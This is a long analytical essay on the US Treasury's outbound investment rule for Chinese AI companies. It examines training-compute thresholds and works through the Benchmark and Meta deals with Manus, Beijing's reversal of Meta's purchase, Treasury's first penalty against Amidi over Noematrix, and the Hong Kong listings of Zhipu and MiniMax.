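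Estimates based on pretraining tokens also leave out reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it in favour of the attempts that score well. The legal total presumably includes this work, since it is part of training, but Treasury did not explain how to count it. Generating the attempts uses compute, and so does grading them, which often requires another model. The developers of Thomson set aside 32 chips just for grading during each reinforcement-learning stage and included them in the total under the European method, which provides instructions that American investors do not have.

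Post-training can also achieve a lot with little compute. It took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, or less than 0.2%. In that stage, DeepSeek used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It trained V3 partly on reasoning generated by R1, another of its models, and reported a notable improvement. It is unclear whether a distilled model's compute total includes the compute used to train the model it learned from.

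Distillation can be cheaper than learning the same skill from scratch. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a study of models with up to 14 billion parameters, notes that reinforcement learning at this size usually gives worse results than distillation and costs substantially more. The study did not test reinforcement learning, and the comparison may not hold for the largest models. American developers also learn from Chinese models this way. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, Fortune (2026) reported.

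A company can also start from a model whose weights someone else has published. According to Fortune, the American start-up Cursor built its coding agent, Composer 2, partly on a Kimi model. Suppose a Chinese start-up did the same with a published model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and added only 10²² of its own. If only the start-up's own training counts, the model falls below even the notice threshold, despite being very capable. If the original training counts as well, Americans are barred from investing in what could be a very small company.

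Treasury never settled this directly, but the exemption for internal fine-tuning points to the second reading. The exemption covers the compute test for the ban as well as the tests based on use. Fine-tuning for a company's own purposes would almost never take 10²⁵ operations by itself, so the exemption would hardly be needed unless the original developer's training counted too.

The Commerce Department addressed this problem more explicitly in its abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. For models derived from published weights, the rule counted the additional training and set a limit of at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the National Law Review. That limit could also rise as developers published larger models, whereas Treasury's thresholds stay fixed until officials change them.

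### The case for a compute threshold

A compute threshold is still easier to apply than a judgement about purpose. One commenter told the Department of the Treasury that a threshold, despite its limitations, was easier to administer than other criteria. Treasury observed that in some cases investors would not have to assess a developer's intentions at all.

Investors are also better placed than outside researchers to learn how many operations a company used, because they can ask it and write the answer into the contract as a warranty. The rule calls for a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", and evasive answers count as a warning sign. A developer desperate for money might understate its compute, but it would have to lie to its own shareholder, who could check the answer against chip purchases and electricity bills.

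The alternatives to compute thresholds also have problems. Officials rejected a list of forbidden companies because it would miss some and need constant revision, and because companies could restructure to stay off it. They rejected licences for individual deals as slow and expensive to run. Benchmark scores would be closer to what officials care about, but developers can train for a test, and tests go out of date. Treasury left open using better measures of capability later.

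The thresholds also leave most small companies outside the rule. A start-up that trains a modest model to read X-rays or predict crop yields will usually stay below 10²³ operations, so Americans can fund it without notifying the government. Few developers of large language models stay below that threshold, since DeepSeek could have reached it in under two days in 2024. But exceeding it only requires the investor to file a notice within 30 days of completing the deal. The rule prohibits investment above 10²⁵ operations, a threshold a hundred times higher.

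Compute tracks capability to some extent. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, in a comparison that ran to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The American companies generally had far more compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute at more than ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Moonshot also seems to believe in scale. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argued in its K3 report that open developers had improved post-training quickly but had barely increased the size of their models. It warned that applying ever better post-training to models of similar size would make them more alike, while the strongest closed models pulled further ahead.

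A week before Moonshot, a company with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3, the research firm SemiAnalysis called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Early assessments then put K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, though still behind the best American models. Compute apparently still limited Chinese developers in mid-2026, but less than one would expect from the gap in spending.

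A harder problem is that any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ operations would rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. As chips improve, a threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models will cover ordinary ones. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers build more capable models below the threshold. Raising it would exclude the ordinary models but also exempt more of the capable ones, so regular updates are only a partial solution.

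### Know-how below the ban threshold

Below 10²⁵ operations, an American fund can buy shares, take a board seat and introduce the founders to its contacts, provided that it reports the deal where necessary and no other test prohibits it. The thresholds therefore make sense as a barrier to know-how transfer only if the companies below them would gain less from the know-how or be less dangerous with it.

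There is a good argument that companies below the thresholds have more to gain in technical know-how. A developer with plenty of chips can make up for a mediocre method by training for longer, but a developer short of chips has to find a better method. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had concentrated on research and efficiency. Between DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, efficiency gains made up for more than half of the computation.

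Know-how remains useful above 10²⁵ operations. A method that halves the computation saves ten times as many operations on a run of 10²⁵ as on one of 10²⁴. Very large runs also need skills that small ones don't, such as keeping thousands of chips working together for months. DeepSeek reported that it never had to restart V3's pretraining from an earlier point, which many smaller developers would struggle to match. The value of know-how therefore depends on what a developer lacks, and the total number of operations it uses in training is a poor guide to that.

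The threshold also measures the wrong activity for identifying who is gaining know-how. Developers learn which methods work by running many experiments before the final training run. DeepSeek left those experiments out of its published costs for V3. For MiniMax and Zhipu, Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for a minority of spending on research and development compute. A company could learn from hundreds of experiments without crossing a threshold, as long as each used fewer than 10²³ operations.

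Managerial know-how probably helps young companies most, and a new AI company has usually trained nothing. Sequoia China, for example, backed Moonshot years before K3. Treasury's definition of "develop" includes design work, so an investor could not safely ignore a start-up's plans for a huge model. But the ban refers to a system that "is trained" with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a start-up that has only planned a model has no such system. If the ban applies only once a model exists, an American fund could help such a company through its first years and would have to stop buying shares when the company trained a model above the threshold. By then the fund would already have given much of its advice, and it could keep the shares it had.

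The compute thresholds matter less for DeepSeek's own know-how. A Chinese hedge fund financed the company in its early years, and DeepSeek itself developed many of its efficient methods, then published them. Other Chinese developers can read how it trained V4 without an introduction from an American investor.

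## Benchmark, Meta and the disputed nationality of Manus

Manus sells an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks, such as researching a market or building a website, with little supervision. Unlike DeepSeek, it runs its product on models that other companies trained, and it accepted American money. The venture firm Benchmark led a funding round in April 2025, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought the company that December. The American government questioned Benchmark's investment, and the Chinese government reversed Meta's purchase.

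### Benchmark's $75 million round

Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Its first product was a browser extension that gave users several AI models in one place. According to *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), it raised $10 million in 2024 and turned to building an agent. The company released Manus in March 2025, and the demonstration video spread so fast that some people spoke of a second DeepSeek moment.

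Benchmark led a $75 million round the next month. Song Sihang (2026), in *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期*, puts the company's valuation at about $500 million, so the investors in that round together bought roughly 15% of it. Benchmark makes few investments, and its early ones included eBay, Twitter, Uber and Snap. Its backing therefore gives a start-up much of what Biden's order called "enhanced standing and prominence". But Manus was already famous when Benchmark invested, so its later success is weak evidence of what Benchmark added.

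Other American investors were angry. Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund said, "You're just investing into your enemy" (Bloomberg, *Benchmark's Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI*, 2025). Republican senators said the deal helped the Chinese government and suggested that Congress act.

After this criticism began, the Treasury asked Benchmark whether the 2025 rule covered its investment and, if not, why not. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported the inquiry on 9 May. Benchmark had not notified the Treasury of the deal because several law firms had advised that it did not need to, on the grounds that Manus did not develop its own AI models and was not technically a Chinese company. The law firm Proskauer told its clients that such questions can be hard to answer for many deals.

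Neither the Treasury nor Benchmark appears to have said publicly how the inquiry ended. The first penalty under the rule concerned another company, Noematrix. Benchmark no longer owns a stake in Manus, but an investor that failed to file a required notice has still broken the rule even if it later sold its shares.

### Products built on other companies' models

Manus is what the industry calls a "wrapper", software built around someone else's model. Benchmark's lawyers argued that a company making a wrapper does not develop AI.

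The wording of the rule gives them little support. US Treasury's *31 CFR 850.211* (2024) defines "develop" as engaging in "any stages prior to serial production", such as design, substantive modification and the testing of prototypes. The list suits factory goods better than software that changes every week, but Manus's engineers plainly designed, built and tested their agent.

US Treasury's *31 CFR 850.202* (2024) defines an AI system broadly, to include systems that use data to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and also any application or tool that "operates in whole or in part using" such a system. An agent running on Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, fits those words, even if the lawyers could argue that an agent is not itself an AI system. Manus therefore developed an AI system under the rule, even if it never trained a model from scratch.

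That alone does not bring the company under the rule, because the system must also meet one of the tests for its use or its training compute. There is no public evidence that Manus built its agent for military, intelligence or police use, and general office work is not a listed use. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on the amount of training compute and on whose training counts. Manus used models from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others, and fine-tuned some of them, according to Semafor.

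The agent was almost certainly below the notice threshold of 10²³ operations if only Manus's own training counts, but probably above it if the original training of each fine-tuned model counts as well. Even a model with 7 billion parameters, which was small by 2025, takes about 6 × 10²³ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens.

An even broader interpretation would include models that Manus only rented, such as Claude. Their training may well have taken more than 10²⁵ operations, which would have made Benchmark's investment illegal. But this interpretation would also bar Americans from investing in a Chinese travel agency that had built a booking assistant on Claude. The Treasury probably did not intend that.

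The text best supports counting the fine-tuned models. Its definition of "develop" includes substantive modification, and Manus could not use the exemption for internal fine-tuning because it sold subscriptions. Benchmark could still argue that the fine-tuning was too light to be substantive, and outsiders cannot check that. But the broader claim that a wrapper company develops nothing is hard to defend.

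If the lawyers' advice was wrong, it would not have protected Benchmark. Under the standard the Department of the Treasury proposed in 2024, an investor's duties depend on whether it knew the relevant facts or could have learned them through reasonable inquiry. Benchmark presumably knew where Manus's staff worked and what they did with the models. Its lawyers' opinion was about what the law meant. The Treasury might still have considered that opinion when setting a penalty.

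If the fine-tuned models counted under the outbound investment rules, Benchmark's mistake was probably failing to file a form. Filing it would have given officials information without stopping any transfer of know-how.

### What a wrapper company knows

Benchmark's lawyers also argued that Manus did not advance AI in China, because it did not train the models it used. This argument concerns the purpose of the rule and is only partly convincing.

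Semafor pointed out that many recent gains had come less from training than from new ways of running models, such as having a model work on a problem several times. A company that builds agents could contribute to that work. Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had written that its agent showed "emergent capabilities". In 2024 he had also published several models from an attempt to reproduce o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, along with what he had learned.

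Later versions of the product suggest that this kind of skill has some value. Manus 2.0, released in September 2026, has a new harness, the software that directs the underlying models. Deutscher reports that the company expects the harness to cut token use by 23.2% on some tasks and to speed up processing by more than 28%. If the company's figures are right, these gains come from better engineering around the model, which a threshold for training compute would not capture.

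Song Sihang is less impressed, arguing that Manus relied on outside models and open-source software and that competitors could copy its technical framework fairly easily. On this view, its main asset was that users around the world had heard of it first. *Manus第二季，浪子回头* (Gao and Song, 2026) is more sympathetic, crediting the team with betting early that tokens would become very cheap and with setting up its own evaluation team. It also reports that one large technology company started at least seven similar projects in 2025 without taking Manus's users. That could mean that competitors found it hard to match the product, or only its name recognition.

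The Manus team had most of its technical know-how before Benchmark invested. Benchmark was better placed to help with recruitment, American customers and the next financing round, but no public record shows how much of this help it provided.

### The Cayman parent

Benchmark's other defence was that Manus was not Chinese. Butterfly Effect was a Cayman Islands company with employees in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and it kept its data on Western companies' servers outside China.

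As the Department of the Treasury summarised its 2024 draft, a company counts as Chinese if it meets any one of three tests: it is organised under Chinese law, it has its headquarters or principal place of business in China, or Chinese persons own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. The location of its servers is not one of the tests.

| Test | Spring 2025 | After the move to Singapore |
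|---|---|---|
| Organised under Chinese law | No | No |
| Headquarters or main place of business in China | Probably yes | Probably no |
| At least half owned by Chinese persons | Likely, but unconfirmed | Likely, but unconfirmed |

The location test was the most serious problem for Benchmark. By Song Sihang's count, Manus had about 120 employees in China when the firm invested. Xiao Hong, the founder and chief executive, still lived in Wuhan. A company can sell mainly to foreigners and still do most of its work in China. Benchmark might have shown that senior staff elsewhere made the important decisions, but nothing reported about the company in early 2025 supports this.

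Ownership is less clear. The new investors held only about 15% after the round, so the founders and earlier backers still held most of the company. Those backers included the Chinese technology group Tencent, the Chinese fund ZhenFund and HSG, formerly Sequoia China. If the founders are Chinese citizens, as seems likely, their shares count towards the 50%. A fund's nationality is harder to establish, because its managers may work in Beijing while the fund is a Cayman partnership with American investors.

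The draft also covered investment in a non-Chinese parent company if the parent held shares in a Chinese company doing the listed work and that company accounted for more than half of one of the parent's main financial figures. Without this provision, a Chinese developer could have avoided the rule by setting up a Cayman parent company. Butterfly Effect might have met this test through the cost of its Chinese staff, even if most of its revenue came from abroad.

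Manus was probably a Chinese company under the rule in April 2025, which weakens Benchmark's defence based on the Cayman parent. Benchmark's stronger argument was that the agent needed too little training compute of its own to be covered.

### The move to Singapore

Xiao moved to Singapore in July 2025. Manus made the city its headquarters and laid off most of its staff in China. Song Sihang attributes the move to pressure from investors and regulators.

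Moving improved the company's position under the location test but not under the ownership test, because relocating changes neither a founder's citizenship nor HSG's shareholding. To be safely outside the rule, a company that relocates may also have to sell a large share of itself to non-Chinese investors. The ownership test makes it harder for a start-up to escape the rule by renting an office abroad, but it may also catch founders who really have left China and want to build a company elsewhere.

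For the transfer of know-how, where the employees went matters more than where the company is based. The American rule was meant to keep know-how from reaching China, but the engineers who moved took their skills out of the country. The employees who lost their jobs had also helped to build the product, and many were presumably free to work for Chinese competitors. If Benchmark's money did help push Manus abroad, the investment moved some know-how out of China and spread some of the rest among other companies there.

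### Meta's purchase and the buyout exception

In December 2025 Manus was raising money again when Meta asked to meet its leaders to discuss working together. After a few conversations, Meta told the core team that it wanted to buy the company, according to Gao and Song. Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) reported that the two sides reached an agreement in about ten days and that the price was more than $2 billion. The price was over four times the valuation in Benchmark's round eight months earlier. Xiao was to become a vice president at Meta, and about 100 of his staff were to join the Singapore branch of Meta's Superintelligence Labs, its main AI group.

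The American rule probably allowed Meta to buy Manus. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs lists complete buyouts among the rule's exceptions, meaning deals in which an American buyer acquires everything that Chinese owners hold. Under US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule*, a transaction that meets an exception is not a covered transaction, so the buyer need not report it. Fortune (2025) reported Meta's statement that no Chinese ownership would continue after the deal. If that was accurate, Meta met the exception's central condition.

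The move to Singapore helped as well. If Manus had kept its main business in Beijing, its location would still have made it a Chinese company, even with an American owner. Meta might also have argued that the rule did not cover Manus, for the same reasons as Benchmark.

The exception rests on the assumption that a complete buyout should bring know-how to the United States. When an American fund buys a minority stake, the Chinese owners keep the company and gain an adviser. After a complete buyout, they have cash, and an American company employs the staff and owns the code. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was asked whether Benchmark's investment was in the national interest. He replied that America should bring the world's best people to the country and give them access to venture capital there. Meta's purchase came closer to that than Benchmark's investment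 did, although the team would have worked in Singapore.

The assumption is reasonable but can fail. Some of the money from a buyout goes to Chinese investors, who can put it into other AI start-ups. Engineers may learn a great deal from their American colleagues and later go home. A bigger problem, which the Treasury may not have considered, is that another government might force the buyer to return the company.

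### Beijing's order

About a week after Meta announced the deal, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese law on export controls, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment. All three could apply to Manus's departure from China. Engineers who take code to Singapore may be exporting technology, and Chinese founders who build a company abroad may be making an outbound investment.

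The order was instead based on China's security review measures for foreign investment. On 27 April 2026, the office that handles these reviews at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited what it called the foreign acquisition of the Manus project and told the parties to cancel it. *Manus宣布恢复独立运营* (Cheng, 2026) explains that, under Article 12 of the measures, the buyer in a completed deal must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the investment.

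Reviews of this kind normally concern foreigners investing in China, whereas Meta had bought a Singapore-based business with a Cayman parent. The Chinese measures also cover indirect investment, and the office's phrase "Manus project" did not tie the decision to any one legal entity. Beijing, like Washington, evidently gave more weight to where the business had come from than to where its parent was registered. Meta replied that the deal fully complied with the law. Singapore's government later said it respected other countries' security concerns and that the affair had not broken local law, according to a headline in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

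Chinese officials gave national security as the reason but did not publish a detailed argument. The team had formed in China, hired there and raised its early money partly from Chinese investors. It had then moved abroad and, about five months later, agreed to sell the whole company to an American competitor of China's largest technology companies. Officials probably reasoned that if the sale stood, other founders could use the same route, and China would keep losing teams just as they became valuable. American law gives the president a comparable power to reverse foreign purchases of American companies.

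The order also has drawbacks for China. Gao and Song note that some observers saw it as the end of founding a company in China and selling it to Americans. A founder who hopes for such a sale now has a reason to leave before hiring anyone in Beijing, and a foreign fund has a reason to pay less for shares it may not be able to sell. After the decision, the Chinese government insisted that it still welcomed foreign investment in technology.

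American officials had worried that a firm like Benchmark would pass know-how to a Chinese company. China worried about the reverse, that Meta would acquire a finished product and the people who knew how to improve it. Both concerns can be valid because they involve different know-how. Meta stood to gain much more than Benchmark could have given, since Meta was buying the whole team, while Benchmark could offer only a partner's time and contacts.

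### China's wider restrictions in 2026

Beijing made its decision while tightening scrutiny of American investment in Chinese start-ups that develop advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). So both governments now discourage some of the same deals. A Chinese AI company that wants an American backer may have to satisfy officials in Beijing as well as the investor's lawyers in Washington.

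By early June 2026, China had also introduced new rules on outbound investment. A headline in Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) links them to worries about technology spreading from industries in which China is strong and about companies moving production lines abroad. The rules deal with Chinese companies and investors going abroad, so they matter more than the American ones to a founder planning a move to Singapore.

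Evidence of restrictions on the founders is more limited. In March 2026 reports circulated that China had barred Manus's executives from leaving the country, and a foreign ministry spokesman said he was not aware of this. Gao and Song write that the three founders spent the months of the investigation in Beijing and ran the Singapore office by daily video call. That would fit an exit ban, but the founders may also have stayed to deal with the investigation. If officials did keep the founders in China, those officials had more direct control over the company's know-how than any rule about shares could give them.

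### The separation

Meta began to separate the two businesses that spring. It barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems from the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reports that Meta also told its own employees to phase out Manus.

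In August Manus announced that it would delete data that some users had created since 29 December 2025, the day of Meta's purchase. Those users could back up their data and restore it afterwards. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus attributed the deletion to regulations in jurisdictions it did not name, and said that it stored its data in the United States and Singapore. On 1 September it resumed business as an independent company under Xiao, Ji and their co-founder Zhang Tao. Xiaojing (2026) noted in *Manus正式恢复独立运营，原创始团队继续领导公司* that Manus did not disclose how it had divided its intellectual property from Meta's.

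Reversing an acquisition can return shares and files more easily than know-how. Meta had owned Manus for about five months before closing off its systems. In that time, Manus's engineers may have seen how Meta, one of the world's largest AI developers, organises its work, and Meta's may have studied how Manus built its agent. Meta then put more effort into its own agents and released an app called Muse. No public evidence shows that either company used what it had learned from the other. But by reversing a complete buyout, Beijing may have given a Chinese-owned company more exposure to American technical know-how than Benchmark's minority stake could have.

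China did recover the team. Gao and Song report that none of its 150 or so members resigned during the months of uncertainty. The Information, an American technology publication, put Manus's revenue at about $500 million a year in June, up from $100 million when Meta bought the company. Gao and Song give a figure above $300 million.

### Who owns Manus now

A group of former shareholders, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion. Benchmark, the largest shareholder before Meta's purchase, did not take part. Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder. This account comes from one unnamed person close to the company, quoted in Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026).

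In October 2026 Manus raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund investing again. The reported valuation was about $4 billion, roughly twice what Meta had paid. Manus has not published the size of each owner's stake.

The company is also rebuilding its business in China. It has been assembling a team to make products for the Chinese market and is working with Chinese model developers, according to *Manus官宣5亿美元新一轮融资* (Yang, 2026). In June The Information reported that the company was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could prepare it for a listing in Hong Kong. A source told Reuters that it will not begin the listing process before 2027.

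An American fund that wanted to invest in Manus today would find it harder to argue that the company is not Chinese, particularly if Manus adopts the Chinese joint venture. Under the 2025 rule, the fund could still rely on the argument about training compute. The 2026 proposal would remove that defence by banning investment in any Chinese AI developer, so the fund would have to show that a company building agents on other developers' models does not develop AI.

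## The first penalty, over an investment in Noematrix

Treasury has announced only one penalty under the 2025 rule, over an investment of about $92,478, far less than Benchmark's round in Manus. On 19 April 2025 a Chinese fund bought into Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, known in English as Noematrix, a private company that makes AI for robots. The fund was a subsidiary of Amidi, LLC, which is also the parent of the start-up accelerator Plug and Play Tech Center. An accelerator helps young companies with mentoring and introductions, often in return for a small stake.

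Amidi did not report the investment, and Treasury fined it $200,000, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Treasury imposed the fine in July 2026 but announced it on 7 October, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

### What Amidi had to report

Under US Treasury's *Notification of actions of a controlled foreign entity* (2024), an American firm must report any deal by a foreign company or fund it controls if it would have had to report the deal had it made it itself. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *US Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025), a US person controls a foreign entity if they hold more than half of the votes among the entity's owners or on its board, are its general partner or managing member, or, where the entity is a fund, act as its investment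 adviser. A general partner can therefore control a fund while owning very little of it. Treasury did not say which kind of control Amidi had.

Without this duty, an American firm could set up a fund in Shanghai and invest through it without telling anyone. The duty would also apply to yuan funds like those the House committee described, if an American firm still controlled them. It would not apply to a fund that had separated from its American parent but kept the parent's methods and contacts.

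Noematrix probably came under the rule because its AI is intended to control robots, though Treasury did not name the test it applied. If Noematrix had met one of the tests for a ban, Amidi would have had to take "all reasonable steps" to stop its fund from investing. McDermott Will & Schulte give staff training, internal reporting and audited controls as examples of such steps.

If the fund completed its purchase on 19 April, the 30-day deadline for reporting it fell on 19 May 2025.

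The US Treasury's *Content of notifications* lists what the report should have contained. Amidi would have had to give its commercial reason for the investment, the value, the shares, votes and board seats that it and its affiliates held afterwards, and any agreement or option to invest more. It would also have had to name Noematrix's ultimate owner, give the names and titles of its directors and managers, describe the relevant technology, and list the known uses and users of its products. An investor that cannot get some of this information must explain how it tried. Investors must also keep pitch decks, investment agreements, side letters and their research on the company for ten years, and hand them over if Treasury asks.

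The list does not cover mentoring, introductions or technical help. An investor must declare a board seat, but an accelerator can coach a company for a year without having one. A pitch deck or side letter might describe such services, though officials would have to request the document to see whether it does.

### How large the fine was

The maximum civil penalty is the greater of a fixed sum and twice the value of the deal. The fixed sum was $377,700 in 2025, according to *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025), and may have risen slightly with inflation by July 2026. Twice the Noematrix investment is about $185,000, so the fixed sum applied. Amidi paid a little over half the 2025 maximum, and more than twice what its fund had invested.

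Small investments therefore carry the largest risk in proportion to their size. An investor that fails to report a $50,000 deal could owe more than seven times the investment, compared with twice the investment for a $50 million deal. This fits the know-how theory fairly well, because some investors who put in little money also give a lot of help. The fit is probably accidental, though, since the penalty formula comes from the emergency powers law that underlies many American sanctions.

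The US Treasury has not explained how it set Amidi's fine at $200,000. When it announced the fine, it referred to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025), which lists factors that could raise or lower a penalty. These include harm to national security, whether the investor was careless or acted on purpose, the seniority of the people who knew, and how much the firm spends on compliance. Investors who report their own violations and cooperate can expect better treatment.

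Other investors would have learned more about how strict Treasury is from an explanation of why Amidi did not file than from the $200,000 penalty. A parent company could easily overlook a $92,000 purchase by a subsidiary on another continent, but somebody at Amidi may have known about the purchase and decided not to file. Wilful violations can also bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, but Treasury announced only a civil penalty.

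Treasury can force an investor to sell only if the deal was banned, so even after the fine, Amidi's fund was free to keep its shares in Noematrix, and Plug and Play was free to help the company.

### How Treasury found the deal

Treasury said it had found the investment through "regular and ongoing compliance and market monitoring", which could cover many kinds of information. Its guidance mentions information from other government agencies, public sources, tips and the investors who file reports. Chinese start-ups often announce their funding rounds and name the investors, so an official may have read about this one. Another American investor in the same round could also have reported it.

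Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025) describes how officials approached other investors. They first emailed to request a phone call about a "confidential and time-sensitive matter", without naming the deal. They gave the details on the call and then emailed a list of questions, including how the investor had considered the rule while examining the company.

Three people, all former CFIUS officials, handled this work in May 2025. David Shogren, who used to lead monitoring and enforcement for CFIUS, directed the office that runs the program, according to Mondaq's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started*. A team of three could not have examined every Chinese funding round in detail. It still learned of a deal worth less than $100,000, which suggests that either its monitoring was quite thorough or somebody tipped it off.

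Cooley's clients received several of these inquiries in the first week of May 2025, when Amidi still had almost two weeks to file. Treasury was evidently looking into other deals by then, including Benchmark's. It fined Amidi about 14 months after the filing deadline. If Plug and Play was advising Noematrix, it could have done so for more than a year before the penalty.

### A small cheque from an accelerator

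The amount an accelerator invests is a poor guide to how much help it gives. A start-up may join mainly for the introductions and treat the money as secondary. The 2025 rule partly accounts for this. It generally exempts limited partners who commit up to $2 million to a fund, because they are passive, while Amidi had to report an investment of less than $100,000.

However, Treasury did not describe any help that Noematrix received, such as a place in a Plug and Play programme, meetings with its corporate contacts or a director from the fund. The suspicion that know-how came with the money is therefore based on what accelerators usually do. The investor was a Chinese fund, and its staff may have had little to do with colleagues in the United States. Firms that make many small investments may also give each company little attention.

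Any help was probably commercial, but a commercial introduction can help a robotics company learn technical skills even if no American teaches its engineers anything. If an accelerator persuades a manufacturer to try a start-up's robots, the engineers learn how their software fails in a working factory, and they may get data that they could not have collected in a laboratory.

If Amidi had filed on time, the rule would still have allowed the same fund to buy the same shares and Plug and Play to give the same help. The two could also have avoided the duty to report by dropping the investment and keeping the mentoring, perhaps for a fee. That might appeal to a firm that values its Chinese contacts more than its small stakes.

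### About 100 notifications

In about the first 21 months of the program, Treasury received about 100 notifications of investments in chips and AI. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs, according to the department.

There are probably fewer deals than notifications. McDermott Will & Schulte points out that Treasury does not accept joint filings, so each American investor in a deal must submit a separate notification. Treasury is also generally not allowed to publish what investors submit, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many companies were involved.

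One hundred notifications in 21 months is about 57 a year. Georgetown researchers counted about the same number of Chinese AI deals with American participation per year between 2015 and 2021. The match is a coincidence and does not show that investment has held steady, because the two figures cover different deals. The older figure covers AI companies of every kind and counts each deal once, however many Americans took part. The notifications include chip companies but leave out banned deals and AI companies that meet none of the tests.

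The number may be low because there was little to report. American investors may have been leaving China for other reasons, such as the difficulty of selling their shares there. The rule also exempts investments that fulfil a binding commitment made before 2 January 2025, so the notifications would not have included some of the money Americans invested in the program's first months.

The rule has probably also discouraged lawful deals. A limited partner in a fund can qualify for an exemption by getting a binding promise that the fund will not use its money for deals that are banned or must be reported under the rule. McDermott Will & Schulte observed in November 2025 that many limited partners were asking for such promises. A fund that agrees can no longer use that investor's money for reportable deals, even though they are legal. The law firm suggested that managers offer to avoid only banned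 deals and tell their investors about reportable ones, so it evidently saw a drawback in the broader promise. It also advised managers to consider the risk to their reputation before making a deal that only had to be reported.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to have disliked this middle category. In May 2025 he told members of Congress that investors should face a red light or a green light, with no "yellow zone", according to a Bloomberg report that Cooley quoted. Uncertainty may stop more deals than officials intended, particularly when legal fees would exceed the planned investment.

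The third possibility is that investors are not reporting everything. Amidi did not, and Benchmark filed nothing because its lawyers thought the rule did not apply. Treasury has said that it monitors investments that may not have been reported, but it has not said how many it has found. One public penalty is not enough to estimate the number, because Treasury may have settled other cases quietly or decided that a late filing was enough.

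Deterrence and a shortage of deals probably explain more of the low number than under-reporting does, at least for large investments, because these attract publicity and the firms that make them usually have lawyers. Unreported deals are more likely among small investments by foreign subsidiaries, where the parent company may not be paying attention. Treasury could make this easier to judge by publishing how many inquiries it has opened and how many ended in a late filing.

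### What notification can do about know-how

With enough notifications, officials can see which American firms keep investing in Chinese AI, which of them take board seats and who uses the products. They can ask follow-up questions, and an investor that does not answer breaks the rule. This information helps officials identify relationships through which know-how could travel. Having to explain a deal to the government may also deter some investors.

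Treasury may not learn of a reportable investment until 30 days after it closes. It does not approve these investments, so it cannot require the investor to give up a board seat or keep its engineers away from the company as a condition of approval. It can penalise an investor for failing to report a lawful deal, but not for helping the company afterwards.

The report also comes too early to record much of an investor's help, because most of its advice comes in the months and years after the purchase. An investor must correct mistakes and supply missing facts as they become available, but it does not have to file again when it finds the company a head of research or a large customer. Officials would learn more from an annual report on directors, recruits and introductions, but investors would find it a nuisance to compile and would have good reason to play down their help.

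## The Hong Kong listings of Zhipu and MiniMax and the routes the rule leaves open

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of large language models, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 and 9 January 2026 respectively. Zhipu had already been on the Entity List for about a year because American officials alleged that it was working with China's military, according to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO*. Its models are almost certainly above the notice threshold, so Americans may not buy a private stake in it while it is on the list. But from 8 January an American could buy Zhipu's shares on the exchange without breaking the 2025 rule or filing anything, because Treasury exempts listed securities.

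### What the two companies raised

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Offer price per share | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Sum raised | HK$4.35 billion (US$558 million) | HK$4.82 billion (US$619 million) |
| Cornerstone investors' part | Just under HK$3 billion | HK$2.7 billion |
| Rise on the first day | 12.4% | 103% |
| Later sales in 2026 | HK$31.41 billion of shares | HK$9.54 billion of shares, HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds |

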